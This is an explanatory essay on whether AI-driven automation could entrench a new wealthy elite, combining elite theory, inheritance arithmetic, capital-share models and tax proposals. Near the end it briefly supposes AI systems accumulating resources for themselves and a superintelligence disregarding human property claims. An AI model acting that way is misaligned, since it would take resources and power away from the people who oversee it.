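# Could AI-driven growth create a lasting new elite, and how quickly have such elites formed before?

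## What an elite is and how its rise can be timed

An elite is the small group that holds a disproportionate share of a society's wealth, offices or coercive power. Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI could create a new elite and make its position permanent. If AI made a few thousand people very rich within a decade, would they become a ruling class, and would that take years or generations? History offers some evidence, because groups have risen quickly before, and historians can often work out how long they took to reach the top, shut others out and fade.

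*Taking Stock* (Ajdacic, Schoenberger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 empirical articles from 2000 to 2024 and found no unified definition of "elite". It cites the sociologist Shamus Khan, who defines elites as people with "vastly disproportionate control over or access to a resource". The resource need not be money, and the articles cover political, cultural and educational elites as well as business owners and the wealthy.

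Wealth, political power and the ability to pass either to one's children often go together, but a person can have one without the other two. Aaron of Lincoln, a Jewish moneylender, was among the richest men in twelfth-century England, but he held no office, and the Crown seized his estate when he died in 1186. The Janissaries, the infantry of the Ottoman sultans, had coercive power but no family fortunes. Gaetano Mosca (1939) notes in *On the Ruling Class* that Mohammed II recruited them mainly from kidnapped Greek boys, and for a long time the rules kept their sons out of the corps. A French count under the Third Republic (1870 to 1940) could leave his title to his son, but the title brought neither an income nor a seat in parliament.

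An aristocracy is an elite whose position passes mainly by inheritance and is protected by law or custom. An elite is entrenched when it can keep its own position and its heirs' position against newcomers and the majority. A person who makes ten billion dollars from AI is still far from belonging to an aristocracy or being entrenched. In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *Hugo Drochon Says Elites Are Inevitable* (2026), the political theorist Hugo Drochon uses Donald Trump to show the gap between wealth and membership of the political elite. Before he took office, Trump was among the richest 1 per cent but outside Washington's political elite, and he won power by challenging it.

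### Mosca, Pareto and Michels

The classical theory of elites comes from three writers. According to Jackson (2021), in *‘Disfigurations’ of Democracy?*, Mosca first asserted in 1884 that a minority rules in every society. The economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced the term "élite" in 1902, and Robert Michels, a sociologist and member of the German Social Democratic Party, applied the idea to political parties in 1911. All three agreed that a minority always rules, but they disagreed about how long the same minority stays in power.

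According to James Burnham's *The Machiavellians*, Mosca argued that minorities rule because they are organised, and a small group that acts together has more power than a large one that does not. Mosca argued that such a group, once in place, tends to become hereditary "in fact if not in law", because the children of officials learn early how to handle public business and most families cannot pay for the years of preparation that open competitive examinations require. Voters in England, France and Italy also kept electing the sons, nephews and sons-in-law of earlier members of parliament. In Mosca's view, legal privilege comes last, as in the late Roman Empire, where public office became hereditary by custom before it became so by law.

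Mosca took the fall of aristocracies as evidence that ruling families don't owe their position to inherited talent, since each generation would then be fitter to rule than the last and no aristocracy would ever fall. He thought aristocracies fall when their particular abilities stop mattering, which can happen when a new source of wealth, a new religion or a new kind of knowledge appears. Newcomers then rise quickly until a long period of stability slows them down again. AI is a new source of wealth, so by Mosca's reasoning it should first unsettle the current elite. Whether anything would later unsettle the AI elite depends on whether another new source of wealth could still arise outside its control, and Mosca's theory cannot settle that.

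Pareto defined an elite by ability. He imagined giving everyone a mark from 0 to 10 in their own line of activity, such as law, chess or theft. The people with the top marks are the elite, and those among them who influence politics are the governing elite. *The circulation of the élites* (2025), an exposition of Pareto with long extracts from his treatise, describes how an elite decays. Its members bring their children into it regardless of ability, while able outsiders accumulate below. The elite weakens as it closes, until it either admits the outsiders or loses power to them. Pareto therefore called history a "graveyard of aristocracies", a remark that Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) takes as its theme.

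Pareto also explained how a ruling class finally loses power. A class that rules by cunning comes to consist of clever people who are poor at using force. People who are good at using force accumulate among the ruled, and they need only a leader to overthrow it, usually a discontented member of the ruling class. Pareto allowed that the dominion of a class that combined intelligence with force "would be perpetual", but he thought that only a few individuals ever have both. That is a limit of human character, so his argument would not apply to a ruling class that could get both from machines.

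Another weakness of the theory is that it gives no timescale. The standard example of a closed elite that degenerated is Sparta's citizen body, which had ruled for centuries when it lost to Thebes at Leuctra in the fourth century BC. The claim that every closed elite eventually falls is compatible with almost any date, so it is little help in predicting whether an AI elite would last thirty years or three hundred.

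In *Oligarchy*, Michels (1966) looked for elites where he least expected to find them, in a socialist party committed to equality. He describes how leaders begin as servants of the members, often unpaid. As the party grows, its business needs expertise and full-time attention, so the members hand it to salaried officials. The officials soon know more than the members, control the party newspapers and have more practice at speaking, and they end up "stable and irremovable". The Social Democrats ran a school for such officials in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the movement, 49 got a post in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour.

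None of this required a fortune, yet some of it could be inherited. Drochon reports in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* that the officials' children grew up in middle-class homes and came to form a party "caste". Michels expected oligarchy to be permanent, though the oligarchs would change. In his account, challengers attack the leaders in the name of democracy, win, merge with the old leaders, and then face challengers of their own. He therefore doubted Pareto's view that one elite replaces another, and thought the old elite usually absorbs the new one.

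Critics have considerably weakened Michels's "iron law". Max Weber, his mentor, objected in a letter of 1910 that domination runs in both directions. A shoemaker and his customer have power over each other, because one needs payment and the other needs boots. Party members likewise have some power over their officials, because they vote and pay dues. The political scientist Robert Dahl later argued that a country of oligarchic parties need not be an oligarchy, provided the parties compete. Drochon replies that Michels had himself named competition between parties as a remedy in 1915. He also cites the finding that the original German refers only to a "tendency" to oligarchy, which seems a better word than "law".

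### Formation, closure and half-life

None of the three theories includes dates, so comparing AI with earlier cases requires separate measures. Formation time is the number of years from when a new source of wealth or power opens until the new group holds most top positions. Closure time is the number of years from then until law or practice shuts newcomers out, which for some elites never happens. If a trade route opens in year 0, the merchants who use it hold most high offices by year 40, and a law restricts those offices to their families in year 100, then formation took 40 years and closure took 60.

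The half-life of an elite is the time it takes for its descendants' share of top positions, in excess of their share of the population, to fall by half. For example, if the descendants make up 1 per cent of the population and hold 21 per cent of the seats in a parliament, their excess is 20 percentage points. One half-life later, the excess is 10 points and they hold 11 per cent of the seats.

Each measure needs different records. For formation, historians can compare land registers or lists of officeholders from before and after the change and count how many of the old names are gone. Land registers work well where land is the main form of wealth, but badly where fortunes consist of shares or ships. Tax records cover more kinds of income, though only what people declare. For closure, a statute that bars newcomers gives only the latest possible year, because custom may have excluded them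 earlier, as Mosca's point about Rome suggests. It is safer to check when new families stop appearing in the lists of officeholders.

Measuring an elite's half-life requires the longest records. Probate files, which list what people owned when they died, allow a comparison between parents and children, but each person appears in them only once, often decades after making the money. Surnames reach further back and let researchers follow a group for centuries without family trees, though they mostly trace the male line. None of these records can yet show a half-life for an elite that is only a few years old, so any figure for the AI fortunes has to come from older cases.

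The arithmetic is short. Suppose a family starts with some advantage over the average, and a fraction b of that advantage survives each generation. After n generations the fraction left is b multiplied by itself n times, or bⁿ. Setting bⁿ equal to one half and solving for n gives

half-life in generations = ln(0.5) / ln(b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by the length of a generation, here 30 years, turns the answer into years.

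| Fraction kept per generation (b) | Half-life in generations | Half-life in years | Advantage left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 23 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2.41 | 72 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 6.58 | 197 | 70% |

The half-life is very sensitive to b when b is high. Raising b from 0.75 to 0.9 nearly triples the half-life, and raising it to 0.95 doubles it again, to about 405 years. A small error in measuring b can therefore change the estimate from an elite that fades within the lifetimes of its founders' grandchildren to one that outlasts most states. The formula does not include the economy's growth rate, so faster growth can change an elite's half-life only by changing b or the length of a generation.

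The formula describes a family's average advantage, but a group's share of the very top positions can fall faster than that. Suppose status follows a bell curve and a group averages two standard deviations above the mean, with the same spread as everyone else. About 37 per cent of its members are then in the top 1 per cent of the population. If the group's average advantage halves, that figure drops to about 9 per cent. A group can therefore lose most of its places in the highest offices while its average member is still well above the population average.

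The half-life also measures only how long families persist, not how long institutions do. A party or a church can keep power for centuries while its leaders come from different families, which is close to what Michels expected.

### The economic terms and the premises about AI

Capital is property that produces income, such as machines, land, buildings, software and company shares. Labour is the work people do for pay. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, its capital share is 40 per cent. If machines took over most jobs and wages fell to 20 out of 100, the capital share would rise to 80 per cent. How far the share moves depends partly on how easily capital replaces labour, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

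Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do practically all the mental work people do. Full automation is a stronger condition, in which machines can do all paid work, including physical work, at lower cost than people. With AGI but without good robots, people would still do physical jobs such as plumbing. Economists who expect AGI or full automation to speed up growth often describe the change in terms of doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double its output. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30 per cent doubles in under three.

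The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If 1 per cent of people owned all the wealth in equal shares, the coefficient would be 0.99, even if a lottery picked a new 1 per cent every year. It doesn't show whether the same families stay on top, which b measures, so a country can score high on one and low on the other.

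The case for a lasting AI elite depends on both kinds of inequality and on political power. The first premise is that AI raises the owners' share of income. That alone would enrich owners in general, including pension funds and governments, so the second premise is that the people who own the most valuable assets now will keep their lead over later investors and rival firms. Otherwise, fortunes could keep changing hands even if the capital share were very high. The third premise is that wealth becomes political control, because a majority that still runs the state can tax or break up a fortune of any size.

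As Drochon told Democracy Paradox, the French sociologist Raymond Aron judged how far such a conversion has gone by asking whether a country's generals, judges, business owners and politicians compete from separate bases of power or belong to one institution. Aron thought they competed in the West during the Cold War, while in the East they were united under the Communist parties. People who suffer under one elite can turn to another only when the elites are divided. When they are united, Aron expected rivals for power to turn to violence because they had no lawful way to compete.

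## Why full automation could keep concentrating wealth

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that large fortunes tend to grow faster than other people's wealth until a war, a heavy tax or a spendthrift heir interrupts them. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, so their lead widens with each generation. Most economists replied that he had overlooked how this accumulation raises wages. As the rich acquire more machines and buildings, each extra machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, so capital income falls behind wages.

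In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this reply is right about the past but wrong about the future. A third hammer adds little when the worker has two hands, but a robot that needs no worker stays useful however many other robots there are. Trammell and Patel conclude that under full automation, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever is richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Within that group, the people who save most would end up richest.

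Writers on AI had discussed a simpler version of this idea for years. Suppose that next year's resources come only from this year's, and that whoever controls a resource also controls what it produces. People who reinvest everything then keep their share of the world's resources indefinitely, while the share held by people who spend shrinks. History has not worked like this, mainly because the most valuable resource has been people, and nobody can own the next generation's labour the way one can own a factory's output. If machines replaced people as the main resource, someone who held 1 per cent of the world's wealth at that point might keep about that share for a very long time.

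### The correction and how it could fail

Economists often analyse this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If firms pay for capital and labour according to what one more unit of each adds to output, then

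capital share = a·K^((σ−1)/σ) / [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]

The ratio of capital income to wages is therefore proportional to K/L raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. This exponent is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when σ is below 1, so more capital relative to labor raises the capital share in the first case and lowers it in the second.

In an economy with a capital share of 35 per cent, owners receive 0.54 for every 1 that workers receive. If capital quadruples while labour and technology stay the same, an elasticity of 0.5 makes the power −1, so the ratio falls to a quarter of 0.54 and the capital share drops to 12 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the power is 0.5, so the ratio doubles and the capital share rises to 52 per cent. The table gives the experiment's other results as multiples of their starting values.

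| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Owners' total income | Return per unit of capital | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | ×1.36 | ×0.46 | ×0.11 | ×1.84 |
| 1 | 35% | ×1.62 | ×1.62 | ×0.41 | ×1.62 |
| 2 | 52% | ×1.82 | ×2.70 | ×0.68 | ×1.35 |
| Infinite | 68% | ×2.05 | ×4.00 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners as a group lose more than half their income by accumulating more capital. This is the correction Piketty's critics had in mind. It disappears in the bottom row, where machines replace workers perfectly. There the return doesn't fall, wages don't rise, and all the extra output goes to owners. Wages don't fall in any row, so the argument is that workers fall behind owners, not that they become poorer.

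### Evidence from the past

Most estimates of the elasticity for the United States are below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It found no agreement on the exact value, and traced most of the differences to how each study modelled technical change. Trammell and Patel read the review as robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but fell to 0.3 after correction for publication bias and two methodological problems.

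Trammell and Patel add indirect evidence. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent for a very long time, which would be an odd coincidence if capital could easily replace labour. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests labour was the scarce input.

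Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since. Their capital share was also lower, though with an elasticity below 1 it should have been higher. I think the critics still have the better case about the past, because both governments regulated capital heavily in those decades, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern after adjusting for depreciation and the price of capital goods and excluding housing.

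Their case applies to the future only if machines keep needing people. Every estimate above describes machines that people built, ran and repaired. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell pointed out that capital receives only about 50 per cent of the income from American computers and electronics once the whole supply chain is counted, because people still do so much of the work at earlier stages. An elasticity estimated in that economy can't show what would happen if machines could also make the machines.

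### Who would receive the income

A higher capital share makes incomes more unequal only if ownership is more unequal than pay, and in the United States it is. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75, above the highest national figure on record, which is 0.63 for South Africa in 2014.

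People hold different mixes of assets, though. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares are more useful to hold in an automated economy, and their ownership is far more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel use these figures to calculate a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for shares, and they think the true number is higher because holdings within the top 1 per cent are also very unequal.

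Private firms further limit who can own capital, since most people cannot buy shares in them. These firms accounted for 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent by the time of the essay. One explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that it wants to keep secret. Outsiders cannot easily judge what such a firm is worth, and only large investors can afford to find out. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue, partly because a firm gains little by listing its shares if a few people already hold most of the money.

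This is also one reason large fortunes may earn higher returns than small ones. Another is that the cost of good advice is roughly fixed, so it takes a smaller fraction of a larger fortune. Piketty's evidence was that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. The measured gaps among households are smaller than his argument might suggest. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) cites work by Andreas Fagereng and co-authors that finds a gap of about 1.5 percentage points a year on safe assets and half a point on risky ones. It also cites an American estimate that the top 0.01 per cent earn nearly three points more on fixed-income assets than the bottom 99.9 per cent. As Trammell and Patel acknowledge, AI could shrink these gaps by making expert advice cheap and by pooling small savings.

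### How the return sets the speed

For a family that lives entirely on its capital, wealth grows at the saving rate multiplied by the return. If two families have saving rates s₁ and s₂ and earn the same return r, then

years for the ratio of their fortunes to double = ln(2) / [(s₁ − s₂) × r]

Suppose one family saves 80 per cent of its income and another saves 40 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent a year, their fortunes grow by 4 and 2 per cent, and the ratio between them doubles in about 35 years. At a return of 50 per cent, their fortunes grow by 40 and 20 per cent, and the ratio doubles in about 3.5 years. If the families start out equal, after 35 years the first is about twice as rich as the second at the lower return and about a thousand times as rich at the higher one.

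Differences in returns also widen the wealth gap between families, but at today's size they do so slowly. If two families each save 80 per cent of their income and one earns 6 per cent while the other earns 5, the ratio of their wealth takes about 87 years to double. Differences in saving matter more than differences in investment skill unless the gap in returns becomes much larger.

A higher return would also make the whole economy grow faster. If all income comes from capital and the average saving rate is 60 per cent, output grows by 3 per cent a year at the lower return and 30 per cent at the higher one. In both cases the ratio between the two families doubles in the time the economy takes to double one and a half times. Faster growth therefore produces the same rise in the ratio in fewer years, but laws still take years to pass. During a four-year delay in introducing a tax, the ratio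 would rise by about 8 per cent at the lower return and more than double at the higher one.

The 50 per cent return is an assumption. In a fully automated economy the return depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more of themselves, and nobody has measured that. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent, at least until natural resources run short.

### Whether owners would take all the income

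In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. If labour keeps some value, the share can reach 100 per cent only if capital grows without limit. Owners keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation plus the compensation they want for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return falls below that sum, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 60 or 70 per cent.

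An elasticity well above 1 is not enough for capital owners to end up with all income, as the economy in the table with an elasticity of 2 shows. Suppose its return on capital starts at 11 per cent before depreciation, about the US figure that Bond and Kremens's data imply. Suppose also that owners stop adding capital when the return falls to 6.3 per cent, which covers 4.3 per cent for depreciation and 2 per cent for waiting. The return reaches that level once capital has grown about 8.5-fold, and the capital share then stops rising at about 61 per cent.

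Better machines could keep the return above that level, but in Albrecht's view rapid improvement also makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, capital has to earn more than 33 per cent a year forever. Trammell and Patel cite a 30 per cent depreciation rate for AI processors. But in June 2026 Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better AI models had made computing power more valuable.

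If Albrecht is right, fortunes would still diverge, but no faster than they can today. Once accumulation stops, owners would earn only 3 to 5 per cent after depreciation. At 4 per cent, the ratio between the two families' fortunes in the example above would take about 43 years to double.

Bond and Kremens reach a related result by a different route. They divide the economy into tasks that people want done, such as providing food, shelter and entertainment, and assume that machines take over more of them each year without ever quite finishing. Owners eventually receive all the income if

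θ / (1 − σ) > A − δ − ρ

Here θ is the yearly rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, assumed to be below 1. A is the yearly output of a unit of capital in a fully automated economy, δ is depreciation, and ρ is the compensation for waiting. Faster automation helps owners of capital, but faster capital accumulation hurts them because abundant machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer and better paid.

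Using US data for 2019, they estimate that the right-hand side is at least 4.8 per cent. For θ they use a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would affect about 5 per cent of GDP within ten years, which gives 0.9 per cent a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, the left-hand side is then 1.8 per cent, well below the threshold. For the left-hand side to reach 4.8 per cent, θ would have to be about 2.4 per cent a year, which means automating half of the remaining human tasks every 29 years. At 0.9 per cent a year, this would take 77 years.

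A threshold of 29 years is not reassuring if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months. But 4.8 per cent is a lower bound, and more productive machines would raise the threshold. The larger limitation is the assumption that some human tasks always remain. Trammell and Patel have in mind a date by which machines can do everything, after which no scarce human task would be left to protect wages.

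Bond and Kremens calculate that even if the economy avoids the threshold, labour's share of income could fall from its present 60 per cent and stabilise at a much lower level. The lower bound is between 8.5 and 18 per cent, depending on the elasticity. In their model, workers' consumption keeps growing even when owners end up with all the income, so inequality becomes extreme without causing absolute poverty.

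In their model, the return also depends on the speed of automation. While labour keeps a stable share, the long-run return after depreciation equals ρ + θ/(1−σ). Their estimates put this at about 3.8 per cent, close to what investors earn now. For a return of 50 per cent, machines would have to take over the remaining human tasks at a rate of 24 per cent a year. In this model, fortunes can diverge within a few years only if automation is that fast.

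### Work that people want from people

Some human work might survive even perfect machines because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this work the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. He expects spending to shift towards it as machine-made goods become cheap, much as American workers moved from farms to factories and offices. Rich households already spend relatively more on such services. In his experiment with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44 per cent and of an AI-made one by 21 per cent.

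Trammell takes the possibility seriously. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows with a small example how labour could end up with nearly all the income. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. If L stays at 1, machine-made goods take about 91 per cent of spending when K is 1, 48 per cent when K is 5, and 1 per cent when K is 10. By then people have so much of what machines make that another doubling is worth less to them than a concert.

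The example depends on machines making only more of the same goods, but Trammell thinks they will also invent new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Instead people got cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending is still close to zero. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Time also limits demand for live performers, because an evening at a concert leaves less time for whatever entertainment AI can offer by then.

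Imas's sector is much broader than concerts and, by his count, employs nearly 50 million Americans. A doctor could belong to it if patients want to hear a diagnosis from a person while machines do the rest. He claims only that labour's share will stay substantial, not that it will hold at its present level. He told Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to settle the matter, such as how much more people would pay to keep a human involved in each service. Demand for human involvement seems likely to slow the fall in labour's share, but there is little basis for saying where the fall would end.

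Whether an elite forms also depends on who buys the services. Money that owners spend on teachers and nurses becomes wages, and those workers can save some of it. Owners who reinvest 80 per cent of a huge income have at most 20 per cent left to spend on services. Trammell expects wealth to collect among people who would rather own more than consume more, so over time the richest owners would be the least inclined to spend their money on human work.

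### Taxing capital

A tax could slow this concentration of wealth. If the first of the two families keeps saving 80 per cent of its after-tax income, a 50 per cent tax on that family's income, with no tax on the second family, would make the two fortunes grow at the same pace, whatever the return on capital. A yearly tax on the first family's fortune would have to rise with the return to have the same effect, from 2.5 per cent when capital earns 5 per cent a year to 25 per cent when it earns 50. Wealth taxes of 1 or 2 per cent would do very little at the higher return.

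Trammell and Patel give two reasons why redistribution might become easier under full automation. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work and enterprise, and that reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Whether owners would allow redistribution depends on political power, and the oil monarchies offer some evidence on that question.

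They also favour taxing large inheritances. By one estimate, about half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live to spend, so the tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. But it applies only once a generation. Over 30 years the ratio between the two families' wealth would grow 1.8-fold at a 5 per cent return and about 400-fold at a 50 per cent return, so in a fast-growing economy an inheritance tax would come very late.

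Albrecht objects that taxes on capital can lower wages. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax and the government taxes away half the return, capital has to earn 8 per cent before tax. It earns more only when there is less of it, and workers with fewer machines produce less, so their wages fall. For small changes, the percentage fall in wages is roughly the percentage rise in the cost of capital multiplied by the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share. A 10 per cent rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by about 5 per cent when capital's share is 35 per cent, and by about 23 per cent when it is 70 per cent.

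This objection is strongest during a transition in which people still live mainly on wages. It matters less near full automation, when most people would depend on transfers funded by a tax on capital. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in their scenario comes from saving. Bond and Kremens find that the tax gives workers the same share of income as deliberately slowing automation would, while slowing growth less.

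Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 per cent return, it takes roughly a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other. At 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. Automated factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Governments can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful to pressure, so Trammell and Patel think the tax would have to be global. Land and other natural resources cannot move, but they earn only about 5 per cent of income, so taxing them would not raise enough to contain inequality.

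### What models of redistribution find

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tested taxes on 2,000 simulated households while machines took over about 95 per cent of tasks. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth was about 0.63. A wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15, while an income tax that funded a universal basic income (UBI), an equal cash payment to everyone, lowered it only to about 0.58. The income tax takes part of what a fortune earns each year, whereas the wealth tax transfers part of the fortune itself to the state.

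The simulation assumes that people report less wealth as the tax rate rises, and that about 2 per cent of household wealth moves abroad for each percentage point of tax. But other assumptions make the tax look more effective than it would probably be. The state receives company shares at book value, so the tax never forces owners to sell into a falling market, and Wossnig himself treats the size of the effect as an upper bound. He also sets the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.6, which preserves the old correction. In each period, 2 per cent of households die and newcomers with little wealth replace them, which builds in the turnover of fortunes that Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end.

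The simulation runs for 600 periods with annual rates of return and depreciation, so the results describe where inequality settles after centuries. They don't show how quickly a tax would work. The low Gini also covers only households. Wealth is spread very equally among them, but the state gradually becomes the majority owner of the simulated economy's capital.

The results change for a country that imports its AI. Wossnig assumes that foreign AI companies charge licence fees worth about an eighth of the country's output. A tax on residents' wealth cannot capture those fees; only a tax at the point of sale or on payments leaving the country can. With only the wealth tax, foreigners come to own about 70 per cent of the capital stock. Ownership could therefore pass to an elite abroad even if a country like Britain taxed its own rich heavily.

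Growiec and colleagues are more favourable to income taxes because they consider after-tax income as well as wealth. If all income comes from capital and the government taxes it at 50 per cent and shares out the proceeds equally, the Gini for disposable income falls by half. Starting from 0.9, the figure for shares, it would fall to 0.45, close to the current American level before redistribution. Ownership would stay just as concentrated. To change that, Growiec and colleagues suggest universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital stock that they cannot sell. In their framework, a tax on the use of AI models would lose its effect because income eventually shifts from AI software to the scarcer chips and robots that run it. The framework also assumes that capital ownership would not become more unequal over time without a policy, which leaves out the divergence between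 high and low savers.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) finds that consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. For a later stage, when AI systems accumulate resources for themselves, it considers taxing the systems directly. A consumption tax could fund a generous basic income, but it spares saving, so a family that reinvests 80 per cent of its income would pay it on only the remaining 20. Trammell and Patel conclude that a flat tax of this kind, shared out equally, would still allow ownership of capital to become completely concentrated. Most people could then live well on transfers while a few families owned the capital that funded them.

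## Whether today's owners would keep their lead

A high capital share would make owners rich as a group, but new people could still join them and old families could still drop out. Both happen today, partly because someone with talent and little money can start a company and keep a large stake in it. The argument that AI would make today's owners' lead permanent depends on that route closing and on the law continuing to protect their property.

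### Why outsiders might stop rising

Money is much better at buying factories and land than at buying exceptional people. L Rudolf L (2024) illustrates this with two rocket companies in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more funding than SpaceX for most of its history and employs almost as many people, yet SpaceX dominates it. A century earlier, the Wright brothers funded their aeroplane with earnings from their bicycle shop and beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight.

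Investors often cannot recognise talent in a field they don't know. Talented people are also scarce, and they tend to care more about their own projects than about a salary. L Rudolf L expects AI workers to remove these obstacles. Once an AI system proves to be an outstanding chemist, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a thousand copies of it, and the copies will have no projects of their own to pursue instead. This assumes that the best systems are for sale. If a company kept its strongest model for itself, everyone else could buy only weaker ones.

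Founders would then lose their advantage, because a venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. L Rudolf L also expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek became influential partly because genius was rare, and AI could make it common. Politics might change least, since voters probably want a human in the job and politicians write the rules. L Rudolf L doubts that governments would choose to level fortunes, and cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that traces every large past reduction to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. In such a society, people would owe their importance to something a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI, as a feudal family might owe its rank to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field.

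Trammell and Patel similarly point out that much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that take customers from older ones, and that founders and early employees own a large part of these new firms. This keeps the biggest old investors from getting all of the biggest new fortunes. If the entrepreneur were an AI system that an investor already owned, this source of turnover would disappear.

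Heirs could still waste a fortune. Trammell and Patel expect families to guard against this more carefully, because without wages an heir who spent the capital could never earn it back. Family trusts can already leave wealth to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly, and an AI trustee may be easier to bind to such a policy than a human one. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American law makes them pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow them if capital earned 50 per cent. Longer lives would also mean fewer inheritances. If lifespans grew faster than the age at which people have children, wealth would collect among the very old unless parents gave it away much earlier.

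Division among children has also cut many fortunes down, but with fast enough growth, even large families would no longer break them up. Suppose the family from the previous section, which saves 80 per cent of its income in an economy with an average saving rate of 60 per cent, splits its fortune among four children every 30 years. At a 5 per cent return, the fortune grows about 1.3-fold relative to the economy in that time, so each child starts with a third of the parents' wealth relative to the economy. At a 50 per cent return, it grows about 9-fold, and each child starts with more than twice the parents' relative wealth.

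Investment risk could still do so. Suppose an investor can repeatedly stake part of a fortune at even odds, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each time. If f is the fraction staked, the fortune's typical growth per bet is

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 20 per cent. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for maximising long-run growth, gives the same answer.

| Fraction staked each time | Typical fortune after 100 bets |
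|---|---|
| 5% | ×2.4 |
| 20% | ×7.5 |
| 40% | ×0.78 |

The investor who stakes 40 per cent loses money in the typical case, even though every bet is favourable. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. So even on their argument, most of today's owners would lose their lead. The elite would be closed to newcomers, but it would also shrink as its cautious and reckless members fell behind.

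### Whether the law would still protect owners

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a reply published in the same week as Trammell and Patel's essay, accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises. But Mowshowitz lists premises they left unstated: that humans survive, hold most of the capital and make sensible decisions about it among far better minds, and that governments respect private property on any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting a human property claim against a superintelligence to waving a crayon note at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that property rights have not historically survived changes of this size.

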